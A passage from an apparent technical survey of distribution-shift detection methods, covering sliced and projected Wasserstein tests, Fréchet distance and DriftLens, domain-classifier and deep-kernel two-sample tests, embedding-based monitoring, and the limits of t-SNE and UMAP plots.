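In one experiment, the correlation between every pair of features rose from 0 to between 0.05 and 0.08. The Wasserstein test missed this change in 53% to 78% of simulations. The KS tests missed it in 91% to 99%, so they detected it about as often as they would raise a false alarm if nothing had changed. The small changes added up along the direction that weights all 100 features equally, where the variance rose from 1 to between 6 and 9. This is far easier to detect than a change confined to one pair.

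When every mean instead rose by 0.04 standard deviations, the Wasserstein test missed the change 95% of the time, while the KS tests always caught it. These results partly reflect the sample sizes, but a team with a fixed amount of computing power faces the same trade-off.

Tan and colleagues propose splitting the data into batches, computing a distance for each batch, and comparing the distances with a t-test. With 50 batches of 100 rows, the Wasserstein version missed a 1% rise in every feature's variance in 16% of simulations, compared with 93% for the permutation test. However, batching made the correlation changes harder to detect, and the batched test missed them at least 90% of the time.

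### Sliced Wasserstein distance

Sliced Wasserstein distance reduces the problem to one dimension many times over. It projects all the rows onto a line in a random direction, computes the one-dimensional distance between the projected samples, and averages over many directions:

SW_p^p = average over directions θ of W_p^p(θ·X, θ·Y)

Here X is a reference row, Y is a current row, and θ·X is the sum of X's features weighted by θ. In the four-cell example, the distance is 0 along either axis. Along the diagonal, the projected points are at 0, 0.71 and 1.41. Their probabilities are 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 in the reference data and 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 in the current data, so the distance is 0.57. The average over all directions is 0.30.

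Tran and Schreuder (2025) turn this into a permutation test in *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein*. The test takes time proportional to LN(d + log N + B), where L is the number of directions, N the total number of rows, d the number of features and B the number of shuffles. For two samples of 10,000 rows each, with 50 features, 1,000 directions and 200 shuffles, that is about 5 billion steps, compared with around 2 × 10¹⁴ for the exact distance.

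The test provably detects a shift with high probability once SW_p^p exceeds a constant divided by the square root of the smaller of L and n, where L is the number of directions and n is the size of the smaller sample. This rate does not worsen with dimension, and for data in a bounded region, no test can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The rate also implies that L should grow with n.

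However, the guarantee applies to the sliced distance, which can shrink as the table gains features. Adding fifty columns to the four-cell example reduces the sliced distance from 0.30 to about 0.008, because a typical random direction puts little weight on the two features that matter. The average sliced distance between unshifted samples of 10,000 rows is about 0.009 by chance alone. A permutation test accounts for this chance distance, but the shift is still much harder to detect than before.

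Tran and Schreuder's experiments show a similar dependence on the kind of shift:

- When two of 60 normal features became more variable, the sliced test performed about as well as MMD with a Gaussian or Laplace kernel.
- When one sample lay on the surface of a five-dimensional ball and the other filled it, MMD with a Laplace kernel had the highest power. The sliced test came well ahead of MMD with a Gaussian kernel.
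- When the means of 60 normal features shifted, the sliced test had less power than every version of MMD. Adding directions raised its power but took longer.

The test also distinguished images of handwritten sixes from a mixture with 15% nines. In 2,000 runs on unshifted data with 50 rows per sample, its false alarm rate was between 4.8% and 5.0%. Its main practical advantage over MMD is that it doesn't require choosing a kernel bandwidth. None of the experiments changed only the interactions between features.

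### Searching for the most informative direction

Projected Wasserstein distance is measured along the direction, or small set of directions, in which the samples differ most. With a single direction, it is also called max-sliced Wasserstein distance. In the four-cell example, that direction is the diagonal, and the distance along it is 0.57. Adding fifty unrelated columns doesn't reduce this value, because the chosen direction gives them no weight.

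But the search can find differences that are due only to chance. If the number of features is at least as large as the total number of rows, there is almost always a direction that separates the two samples perfectly, even when the distribution hasn't changed. For example, 1,000 reference images and 1,000 current images with 3,072 values each would look completely different along such a direction.

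One remedy is to choose the directions on half of the data and test them on the other half, which leaves fewer rows for the test. The software Tran and Schreuder used as a baseline does this, with three directions by default. It had the highest power when two of 60 features changed in variance, but it had much less power than the sliced test in the ball experiment, where the shift was the same in every direction.

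*An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) describes the permutation version of this test and an extension by Wang and colleagues that replaces linear projections with nonlinear ones defined by a kernel. It also describes a test by Hu and Lin that calibrates the max-sliced distance by resampling the data with a bootstrap. Tran and Schreuder note that this calibration is valid only in the limit of large samples.

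### Entropic smoothing

The Sinkhorn method changes the optimisation problem to make it easier to solve. It adds a penalty to the cost of a plan:

min over π of Σ π(x, y) · ‖x − y‖ + ε · KL(π ‖ p × q)

The penalty is smallest for a plan that ignores distance and spreads the probability from each x over every y in proportion to q(y). A larger ε therefore gives a more spread-out plan. Sinkhorn's algorithm, covered in two chapters of Peyré's *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025), starts from a table of the values exp(−‖x − y‖/ε). It rescales the rows to match one distribution, then the columns to match the other, and repeats until both match closely. Each pass takes time proportional to the number of entries in the table, so the algorithm is much faster than solving the problem exactly unless ε is very small. The plan is also more stable than an exact one, because a small change in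 the data no longer makes it jump from one arrangement to another.

Smoothing biases the transport cost. With heavy smoothing, the cost of turning the four-cell reference distribution into itself is 0.76 instead of 0. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects this by subtracting half of each distribution's transport cost to itself. In the four-cell example, the divergence is 0.8 with almost no smoothing and approaches 0.19, half the energy distance, as the smoothing parameter ε grows.

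Entropic smoothing thus moves the measure from Wasserstein distance towards a kernel distance. With little smoothing, it needs almost as much data as the exact distance. Heavy smoothing makes it easier to estimate, but unrelated features then weaken it just as they weaken energy distance and MMD.

### Fréchet distance

Fréchet distance fits a normal distribution to each sample and computes W₂ between the two fitted distributions. The result has a formula, so there is no need to search for a plan:

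FD² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean vectors, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With one feature, the second term is the squared difference between the standard deviations.

The distance responds to changes in correlation because it uses full covariance matrices. In the earlier example, the correlation between two standard normal features changes from 0.8 to −0.8. The variance falls from 1.8 to 0.2 along one diagonal and rises from 0.2 to 1.8 along the other. Each diagonal contributes (√1.8 − √0.2)², or 0.8, so the squared distance is 1.6. In the four-cell example, the squared distance is 0.4, half the exact W₂² of 0.8.

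Fréchet distance misses any change that leaves the means and covariances the same. In the earlier example, where three yes/no features switch from an even to an odd number of yeses, the means and covariances match, so the Fréchet distance is zero, but W₁ is 1 because every row must change one answer.

The table compares the true values of these measures for the four-cell example, with and without the fifty extra columns.

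| Measure | 2 features | 52 features |
|---|---|---|
| W₁, exact | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| W₁, sliced | 0.30 | 0.008 |
| W₁, best single direction | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Sinkhorn divergence, heavy smoothing | 0.19 | 0.0006 |
| Fréchet distance, squared | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The sliced and heavily smoothed versions are easy to compute, but their values shrink. The exact distance and the best-direction distance don't shrink this way, but the exact distance is hard to estimate and the best direction is hard to find. Fréchet distance avoids these problems by comparing only means and covariances, so it misses other differences.

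Even so, it requires estimating many numbers. An embedding with 768 values has 295,296 distinct variances and covariances, and with 768 or fewer rows the estimated covariance matrix is not full rank. Estimation error also inflates the distance. For 150 independent normal features with variance 1 and a window of 1,000 rows, the squared distance from a known reference averages about 6 when nothing has changed. But it varies by only around 0.1 between windows, so a calibrated threshold could still detect a shift much smaller than 6.

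### DriftLens

*Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2025) applies Fréchet distance to the embeddings inside a trained classifier. Its method, DriftLens, first reduces each embedding with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the reference data vary most. In most of the paper's experiments it kept 150 components, which reduces the number of variances and covariances to 11,325. DriftLens then computes one distance for the whole window and one for each predicted class.

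To set the threshold, DriftLens draws 10,000 windows from data known to be free of drift, normally the test data, and computes each window's distance from the training data. It discards the largest 1% of these distances and uses the largest remaining distance.

Greco and colleagues tested the method on 17 combinations of dataset and classifier, covering text, images and speech. Most of the simulated shifts added examples of a class the classifier had not been trained on. Others blurred part of each image, or introduced groups of people missing from the training data. The shifted windows usually contained 5% to 20% shifted examples.

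Each method's score was the harmonic mean of its accuracy on unshifted windows and its average accuracy on shifted ones, so a method that always raised an alarm would score zero. DriftLens had the best results in 15 of the 17 cases.

| Average score | DriftLens | MMD | KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger datasets and windows | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Smaller datasets and windows | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

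DriftLens had some weak results that are not visible in the averages, scoring as low as 0.38 in one setting with larger datasets. It took at most 0.2 seconds per window, even with 500,000 reference examples, because it stores only the reference means and covariances.

Part of DriftLens's lead may come from how its threshold was set. The other methods used their default 5% level and compared new data with training data. A network's embeddings of its training examples can differ from its embeddings of fresh examples even when the inputs have not shifted, and a sensitive test will detect that difference. DriftLens accounts for this by calibrating on test data. The difference could explain why the KS test gave many false alarms in some experiments. If every method were calibrated the same way, the gap might be smaller.

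The distances for each predicted class helped to locate the shift. When Greco and colleagues added sea photographs to the input of a classifier of landscapes and buildings, the distances rose most for "glacier" and "mountain" and hardly at all for "forest".

They acknowledge that Fréchet distance ignores everything about a distribution except its means and covariances, and that their windows had nearly balanced classes. PCA also discards some components, and a shift confined to those components cannot affect the distance, however many examples the window contains.

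## Does it help to learn a representation or a classifier first?

Learning a representation or classifier first can help a great deal. A trained model can combine thousands of features into a few numbers, and an ordinary test on those numbers can detect changes in feature interactions that tests on the original features miss. But training uses up data, and no later test can detect a difference that the model has discarded.

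### Testing with a domain classifier

A domain classifier is a model trained to tell reference inputs from current ones. If both samples come from the same distribution, no classifier can beat guessing on inputs outside its training data, so accuracy well above 50% is evidence of a shift. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the test in five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of reference and current rows, and label each row with the sample it came from.
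2. Shuffle the rows and split them into a training part and a held-out part, for example in half.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Report a shift if guessing would rarely do as well.

The last step can use a binomial test instead of permutations, because without a shift the number of correct predictions follows the same distribution as the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. With 20 held-out rows, the probability of 14 or more correct predictions is then 5.8%, and the probability of 15 or more is 2.1%, so a test at the 5% level requires at least 15.

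In the four-cell example, the best classifier labels a row "current" when its two features disagree. This rule is right 90% of the time, so it would get at least 15 of the 20 rows right in 99% of tests.

Logistic regression with one weight per feature gives every row a 50% probability of being current, so its accuracy stays at 50%. A straight boundary between 00 and the other three cells would be right 70% of the time, but the usual fitting method does not favor it. Adding a term for the product of the two features solves the problem.

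The type of classifier determines which shifts the test can detect. A decision tree can represent a shift that appears only in how two features combine, but most trees are built one split at a time, and a split on either feature alone doesn't separate the two samples. If the table also has fifty unrelated columns, the tree finds the right pair only if it happens to split on one of the two features first.

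### What accuracy and log loss measure

Suppose a classifier labels the inputs in some set A "reference" and all others "current". With equal sample sizes, its accuracy is

½P(A) + ½(1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½(P(A) − Q(A))

where P(A) and Q(A) are the probabilities of A under the reference and current distributions. The largest possible value of P(A) − Q(A) is known as the total variation distance, TV, so

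best accuracy = ½ + ½TV

In the four-cell example, the best choice of A is 00 and 11, which has probability 0.9 in the reference data and 0.1 in the current data, so TV is 0.8 and the best accuracy is 90%. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this relation between TV and the best accuracy, and also proves that the accuracy of any other classifier gives a lower bound on TV. If a classifier's true accuracy is 60%, TV is at least 0.2.

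Log loss has a similar link to Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is the average of −ln c, where c is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct sample. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, show that the best classifier gives an input x the probability q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)) of being current. With m(x) for the equal blend of p(x) and q(x), this is half of q(x)/m(x), so a current input contributes ln 2 − ln(q(x)/m(x)) to the loss. Reference inputs contribute the same expression with p in place of q. Averaging over both samples gives

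best log loss = ln 2 − JS

*KGAN* (2017) gives the result in this form. In the four-cell example, JS is 0.368, which is the difference between the log loss from guessing (0.693) and the best log loss (0.325). Any other classifier has a higher loss, so its estimate of JS is too low, apart from sampling error.

If fifty unrelated columns were added to the four-cell example, the best classifier would still be right 90% of the time, but finding the right pair of columns would take more training data.

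### The price in data

Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the power of the test. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + a and there are n held-out rows, the power at the 5% level is

Φ((a√n − 0.82)/√(¼ − a²))

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution. To detect the shift four times out of five, the test needs about 150 held-out rows if the accuracy is 60%, about 620 if it is 55%, and about 15,500 if it is 51%. Holding out more rows leaves fewer for training, which tends to lower the accuracy. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that a flexible classifier makes this trade-off harder, since it can detect more kinds of shift but needs more training data.

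Small models can still do well. A network with a single hidden layer of 20 units was trained to distinguish conference papers on different topics, such as Bayesian inference and neuroscience. With test sizes of 138 to 394, it detected the difference every time for all five pairs of topics. A standard MMD test detected it 88% to 100% of the time.

Predicting which sample each row came from is harder than deciding whether the samples differ, so testing through a classifier may lose power. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, calculated the loss for normal data in which only the means may differ. They found that a linear classifier's power improves with sample size at the same rate as the best possible test's, but is worse by a constant factor. When a weak shift is spread over many features, their formulas imply that the classifier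 needs about two and a half times as many rows for the same power. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) extends the result on rates to several broader classes of distributions.

Part of the loss comes from counting only right and wrong answers, which treats a row that the classifier puts at 51% the same as one it puts at 99%. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the probabilities instead. As in the KL estimate described earlier, these give the ratio of a row's probabilities under the two distributions, so the test approximates the likelihood ratio test, which is the most powerful test when both distributions are known.

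Small batches remain a problem. If ten current inputs are pooled with ten reference inputs and split evenly into training and test sets, the classifier has to get nine of the ten test inputs right to detect a shift. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, consider domain classifiers, trained kernels and reduced representations all poorly suited to small samples. They instead train new classifiers to agree with the deployed model on its training data but disagree with it on the current batch, which should be easier if the batch is unlike the training data. They report a shift if the disagreement rate is higher on the current batch than on fresh data from the original distribution. On batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs from image and tabular datasets, they report higher power than existing methods.

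Domain classifiers have two problems at any sample size. With 10,000 reference rows and 100 current ones, a classifier that always predicts "reference" is right 99% of the time, so the held-out data should contain equal numbers of both. A domain classifier also uses whatever difference separates the samples best, even if that difference doesn't matter. A software version column could give 100% accuracy after a routine update and hide every other change, so such columns should be removed before training.

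### Kernels trained as networks

MMD can also learn from part of the data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, replace the fixed Gaussian kernel with

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) · κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] · g(x, y)

Here φ is a neural network, κ is a Gaussian kernel on its outputs, g is a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. They train the kernel on one part of the data to maximise MMD² divided by its estimated standard deviation, a ratio that approximates the test's power in large samples. They then run a permutation test with the trained kernel on the other part.

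The domain classifier is almost a special case of this method. Suppose a kernel equals ¼ when a classifier labels both rows "reference" and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues show that MMD with this kernel equals the absolute difference between the classifier's accuracy and 50%, which is 0.4 for the best classifier in the four-cell example. Training a domain classifier fixes the whole decision rule, while training a deep kernel fixes only a representation, and the held-out data are then used to determine how the samples differ within it.

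The table gives the power of three tests in three of their comparisons. The test in the second column uses the classifier's accuracy, the one in the third uses its average score in each sample, and the one in the fourth uses a deep kernel.

| Data | Accuracy | Average score | Deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten features, one pair's covariance differs | 47% | 59% | 66% |
| Real and computer-generated digits | 65% | 71% | 99.6% |
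| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 photographs | 45% | 53% | 74% |

The deep kernel has only a modest lead in the first row, which is an interaction change. The kernel's training objective mattered more than its form. The same deep kernel had a power of only 30% on these data when trained as an ordinary classifier instead of to maximize test power.

The last row covers CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to collect a fresh test set from the same distribution as CIFAR-10. Image classifiers are noticeably less accurate on it, although an earlier test with a domain classifier found no difference between the two sets of images. A Gaussian kernel with an optimised bandwidth detected a difference only 32% of the time. The deep kernel detected one 74% of the time, but it used 1,000 images from each set for training and 1,031 for testing, which is more than many monitoring windows contain.

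### Representations that stay fixed

Training a new classifier for every window takes a lot of compute, and a team can avoid it by choosing a representation once. Two options from earlier sections are PCA, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, and random projections. A third is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input to a short vector and reconstructs the input from it. Image and text monitors often use the embedding from an encoder trained on a different, much larger dataset. In each case, the current sample can be small because training the representation doesn't use it.

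KS tests on such values can detect changes in how features interact, because each value combines several features. In the four-cell example, the KS distance is zero for each feature alone, but the first principal component is proportional to the sum of the two features. The share of rows where this sum is 0 falls from 0.45 to 0.05, which gives a KS distance of 0.40, above the threshold of 0.19 for two samples of 100.

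The same applies to units in a neural network. A unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 when both features are "yes" and 0 otherwise, so its average falls from 0.45 to 0.05. In the earlier example, where three yes/no features switch from an even to an odd number of yeses, the distribution of every pair stays the same, but the sum of all three has a KS distance of 0.50.

Whether a representation contains the right mixture depends on how it was chosen. PCA works well in the four-cell example because the two features usually agree in the reference data. Their sum has a variance of 0.90, or 0.45 after scaling to unit length, compared with 0.25 for each unrelated coin-flip column. Given enough reference rows, PCA would still find this direction among fifty such columns. If the two features were independent in the reference data and only later began to agree, this direction would have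 the same variance as the unrelated columns, and PCA would not favor it. Random projections don't depend on the reference data, but as we saw earlier, they give little weight to any one pair in a wide table.

An autoencoder keeps whatever helps reconstruct reference inputs, and a pretrained encoder keeps whatever helped with its original task. Neither was trained to preserve the differences that may later appear between the reference data and new data.

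Testing each value of an embedding separately still misses changes in how the values depend on one another. DriftLens and ASK-NN compare whole embeddings instead.

### The deployed model's own outputs

A deployed classifier already reduces each input to a few numbers, its predicted class or class probabilities. Black box shift detection runs a two-sample test on these outputs. Lipton and colleagues developed it for label shift. The probability of predicting class i in the current data is then

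q(predict i) = Σⱼ p(predict i | class j) · q(class j)

The first factor comes from the confusion matrix, which records how often the model predicts each class for inputs from each true class. These rates stay fixed under label shift, so developers can estimate them from labeled validation data.

Suppose a model flags 90% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it. If 5% of patients have the disease, the model flags 14% of all patients. If it later flags 30%, solving 0.30 = 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) gives s = 0.25, so a quarter of patients now have the disease. The equation has one solution because the two flag rates differ, which makes the confusion matrix invertible. If the model flagged 30% of both groups, it would flag 30% of patients however common the disease became, and the test could not detect the change.

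On images of handwritten digits, Lipton and colleagues found that this test had more power than kernel tests on the images themselves, and nearly as much as a test that could use the true labels. More accurate classifiers gave more power. The number of pixels matters only through its effect on the classifier, because the test compares one-dimensional outputs.

If the flagged share rose to 30% because of a new X-ray machine, as in the earlier pneumonia example, the equation would still give a disease rate of 25%, which would be wrong.

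For shifts other than label shift, this method can detect only changes in the distribution of outputs. In the four-cell example, a fraud model that flags disagreement between the two features would flag 90% of payments instead of 10%, which is easy to detect, but a model that uses only the first feature would produce the same outputs as before. Ignoring shifts that don't affect the model may be an advantage, but predictions can also change in ways that cancel out. If 5% of patients move from flagged to unflagged and another 5% move the other way, the share flagged stays the same.

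### What a representation leaves out

Different inputs can have the same embedding, and a test on the embeddings cannot detect a shift among those inputs. In the four-cell example, the sum of the two features is 1 for both 01 and 10. If every 01 row became a 10 row, the distribution of the sum would not change, although each feature's distribution would.

An encoder can never increase the total variation distance between two distributions, because any set of embeddings corresponds to a set of original inputs. The best classifier on embeddings therefore can't beat the best classifier on the raw inputs. Representations help only because they give a test fewer numbers to compare or make an important difference easier to find in a limited sample.

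Liu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for kernels. A characteristic kernel applied only to a network's outputs remains characteristic if and only if the network gives every input a different output. Their formula also multiplies by a kernel on the raw inputs, which makes MMD positive for every shift. A shift that the network ignores may still take a very large sample to detect.

They also note that, with unlimited data, a single randomly weighted sum of the features is almost always enough to tell two given distributions apart. But the weights have to be chosen independently of the shift. Someone who knows a fixed encoder can look for changes that it ignores. If a monitor keeps 150 principal components of a 768-value embedding, an embedding can move in 618 independent directions without changing any monitored value. An attacker would still have to find real inputs that move the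 embedding this way, but could test candidates privately if the encoder is public. One defence is to add a test on randomly chosen projections and keep their weights secret.

### When the encoder changes

Updating an encoder can change every embedding even when the inputs stay the same. For example, a retrained encoder might produce the same values in a different order. The embeddings would contain the same information, but a KS test on the first value would compare two different quantities and probably report a shift. A team should therefore keep the original reference inputs, not just their embeddings, and pass both samples through the same version of the encoder.

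Anything trained on the old embeddings can fail too. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such updates for classifiers that flag toxic comments. They trained logistic regression on embeddings from two Qwen language models, then added random noise to the embeddings of test comments and rescaled them to length 1. Without noise, the classifiers ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one 85% to 90% of the time. At a noise level of about 0.02, this fell to around 50%, no better than guessing. Average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had confidence above 0.8. A monitor that tracked only average confidence could easily have missed the failure.

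The noise rotated the embedding by roughly 31 degrees, although Sahoo and colleagues describe the rotation as about 1 degree. They added noise of 0.02 to each of the embedding's 896 values, which are typically only about 0.033 in an embedding of length 1. The combined noise has a length of about 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding.

They also report a similar collapse after adding one fixed vector to every embedding. This is hard to explain, because it adds nearly the same amount to every comment's score and should hardly affect the ranking. They acknowledge, too, that real model updates may behave differently from their simulations. The study is therefore stronger evidence that confidence is a poor warning sign than that tiny changes break classifiers. Their recommendation to retrain such classifiers after every update and check them on labeled data makes sense either way.

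### Structured descriptions of language model traffic

Privacy rules can prevent a company from reading the messages its users send to a language model. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications via Proxy* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's solution, PROXYDRIFT. A language model inside the protected system describes each query in 17 categories, such as intent, formality and subject. The system measures four other properties directly, including length and language. Only these 21 descriptors leave the protected system. Microsoft uses PROXYDRIFT in an office software suite with hundreds of millions of users, mainly to check whether its test queries still resemble real traffic.

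For each descriptor, PROXYDRIFT computes d, the square root of the JS divergence, scaled to run from 0 to 1. It then shuffles the test set's shares among the categories 50,000 times and averages the resulting distances. The score is

1 − d / (average distance after shuffling)

with negative values set to zero. Suppose 70% of real queries are short, 20% are medium and 10% are long, while the test set has shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. The distance is 0.10, and the average over all six ways of arranging the test set's shares is 0.38. The score is 0.74, which counts as "good" on a scale that starts that label at two-thirds.

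This method shuffles shares among categories, whereas a permutation test shuffles queries between samples. Its score therefore doesn't depend on sample size. With 50 queries in each sample, a chi-square test would find no significant difference between these shares (χ² = 1.4), and with 10,000 it would find a highly significant one (χ² = 277), but the score is 0.74 in both cases. The score indicates how closely the shares match, but can't be used to determine whether a difference is due to chance.

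The overall score is a weighted average over the 21 descriptors. Experts set the initial weights, and the system reduces the weight of descriptors that largely repeat others. Only the weights account for dependence between descriptors, so the score barely changes when interactions between descriptors change. Levit and colleagues generated one set of test queries by drawing each descriptor independently. This set scored 0.897, even though it included implausible combinations such as casually worded requests for legal documents. A set that preserved the main dependencies scored 0.917, and an older, handwritten set scored 0.284.

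The score worked well for finding the large mismatch in the handwritten set. That mismatch also affected quality estimates. Microsoft's assistant averaged 4.29 out of 5 for accuracy on the older queries but 3.71 on the set that matched real traffic. A team could also detect unusual combinations of the 21 descriptors by training a domain classifier on them, which would require no further access to private messages.

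Levit and colleagues also used a language model as a ready-made domain classifier on 100 human queries and 100 synthetic ones. Without guidance, it identified the source correctly 54% of the time, which is consistent with guessing (p = 0.14). When they listed typical signs of synthetic text in the prompt, such as very polished grammar, accuracy rose to 65% (p = 0.00001). The queries were the same in both tests, so the first result showed only that the unguided model couldn't find the difference.

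### Latent tests for driving data

Developers of self-driving cars face a similar problem when they compare software versions. A new version may seem safer only because it drove on easier roads. Lu and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company DiDi, used a month of road tests to train an encoder that turns a 10- to 15-second recording of the car, nearby traffic and the road into 64 values. They then trained domain classifiers on these values, keeping the driving software fixed so that differences would mainly reflect the driving conditions.

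The classifiers distinguished two weeks in the same region with 53.3% accuracy, and two regions in the same week with 66.5%. These figures imply a TV of at least 0.07 and 0.33 respectively, subject to sampling error. Detecting the difference between the two weeks with 80% power would take about 1,400 held-out recordings, according to the power formula above.

Accuracy also gives a better idea of the size of a shift than a p-value does. In simulated data, a small local shift and a large general one both had p = 0.012, because the permutation test used too few shuffles to give a lower value. Accuracy was 53% for the small shift and 65% for the large one.

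Lu and colleagues repeated the test with six types of classifier. The accuracies varied, but the regions always differed more than the weeks. Using 10 or 128 values instead of 64 also made little difference to the overall test, which detected a shift every time. But it greatly affected the results when they tried to locate the shift by looking for groups of similar recordings that the classifier tended to assign to one week. With 64 values, they found more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in and temporary roadworks. With 10 values, the groups were fragmented and hardly overlapped with those found using 64, and with 128 they found no groups.

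All recordings from one drive should go into the same half of the split, whichever domain classifier is used. Recordings from the same drive can share a road, weather and traffic. If one is in the training data and another is in the held-out data, the classifier can succeed by recognising the drive, even if driving conditions in general haven't changed.

A detectable shift may still have little effect on the outcome of interest. The rate of uncomfortable driving events was 6.24% in one week and 6.08% in the other.

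## What can a two-dimensional plot of embeddings show?

A two-dimensional plot of embeddings can suggest what has changed and which inputs to inspect, but it can't establish whether a shift has occurred. To make one, an analyst passes both samples through an encoder, reduces each embedding to two numbers, and plots every input as a point coloured by sample. The analyst then looks for regions with points of only one colour. Differences between the samples can disappear in the reduction, and some reduction methods also create gaps that aren't in the data.

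Research papers use the same kind of plot as evidence. *Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy* (2024) compares several drift detectors by plotting the representations they compute for 500 points, coloured by the distribution each point came from. It cites the clearer separation of colours in its own method's plot as a reason for that method's better results.

### How the plots place points

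A PCA plot uses the first two principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. Points that are far apart on the plot are also far apart in the full embedding, but points that overlap may differ greatly in the dimensions left out. How much the plot leaves out depends on the data. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), two components captured about 49% of the variance in two sets of single-cell measurements, but only 6.6% for 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs with 768 values each.

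The method t-SNE tries to preserve each input's neighbours instead. It first converts the distances from input i to all the others into similarities that add up to 1:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/(2σᵢ²)) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/(2σᵢ²))

The sum covers every input k except i. A setting called perplexity determines the width σᵢ, which is larger where data are sparse. Perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours with non-negligible similarity to i. It would be 30 if 30 inputs shared the similarity equally and the rest had none. On the plot, t-SNE makes the similarity of two points proportional to 1/(1 + squared distance). It then moves the points to minimise the KL divergence between the original similarities and those on the plot.

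UMAP links each input to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, 15 by default in the usual software, and arranges the points so that linked ones lie close together. It pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE does, so its clusters look tighter.

Both methods improve a starting arrangement step by step, and different random starts can lead to different plots. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows UMAP plots of one dataset made with the same default settings. In one plot, points from one class lie in the middle of another class, but in a different plot they don't. Starting from a PCA plot instead of random positions reduces this problem.

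### What the colours can reveal

A new kind of input often appears as a cluster of only current points, because the new inputs are one another's nearest neighbours. If a group of inputs has stopped arriving, its cluster contains only reference points. Broken inputs can also stand out if there are enough of them. For example, a thousand black images from a failed camera would form their own tight cluster.

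A single broken input is harder to see with t-SNE. The method makes each point's similarities to the other points add up to 1, however far away the point is, so it pulls the broken input towards some of the others. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that no finished t-SNE plot of a large dataset can separate one point from the rest by more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest (or 3.3 units, if the rest is less than one unit wide). In practice they seldom saw a gap above 0.2 times the width. When they plotted 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the ordinary transactions, but t-SNE mixed the two together.

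*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless rates t-SNE and UMAP above PCA for finding outliers, based on an earlier study of people reading such plots. The better choice probably depends on the outlier, and making both kinds of plot takes little extra work.

Cluster sizes and the distances between clusters in the plot are poor guides to those in the original data. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) plotted two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and t-SNE made them look about the same size. They also tried three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed the spacing correctly, but lower values made the clusters look equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed the spacing correctly.

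A wide gap between the colours may come from a very slight shift. Adding the same amount to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the t-SNE formula by the same factor, so the plot doesn't change. Suppose inputs in the same cluster are 1 apart and inputs in different clusters are 3 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 100 to both squared distances makes the distances 10.05 and 10.44, which differ by only 4%, but t-SNE produces the same plot. Bergam and colleagues use this property to prove that data with almost no separation can produce a perfectly separated plot.

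Small changes in proportion are also hard to see. If a class grows from 10% to 12% of inputs and each sample has 10,000 rows, its cluster will contain 1,000 reference points and 1,200 current points. Both colours still fill the cluster, but a chi-square test on the counts gives a statistic of 20, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84.

### An interaction change that the plot misses

Suppose a table has 200 features, of which five have variance 3 and the other 195 have variance 1. The correlation between two of the features with variance 1 changes from 0.8 to −0.8. Apart from this pair, all the features are independent.

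In the reference data, the pair varies most along the diagonal on which both features rise together, with a variance of 1.8. The five more variable features each have a variance of 3, so the first two principal components come from them. Their distribution hasn't changed, so the plot looks the same before and after the shift. It shows only 6 of the 210 units of total variance, or about 3%.

Fitting PCA to both samples together makes the pair even less prominent. With equal sample sizes, the two correlations cancel, and the pair has a variance of 1 in every direction.

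A t-SNE or UMAP plot is unlikely to help either. The average squared distance between two rows is 420, and the changed pair contributes only 4 of that, whether or not the rows come from the same sample. A reference row's nearest neighbours therefore come in nearly equal numbers from both samples, so the two samples' colours are also mixed nearly evenly on the plot.

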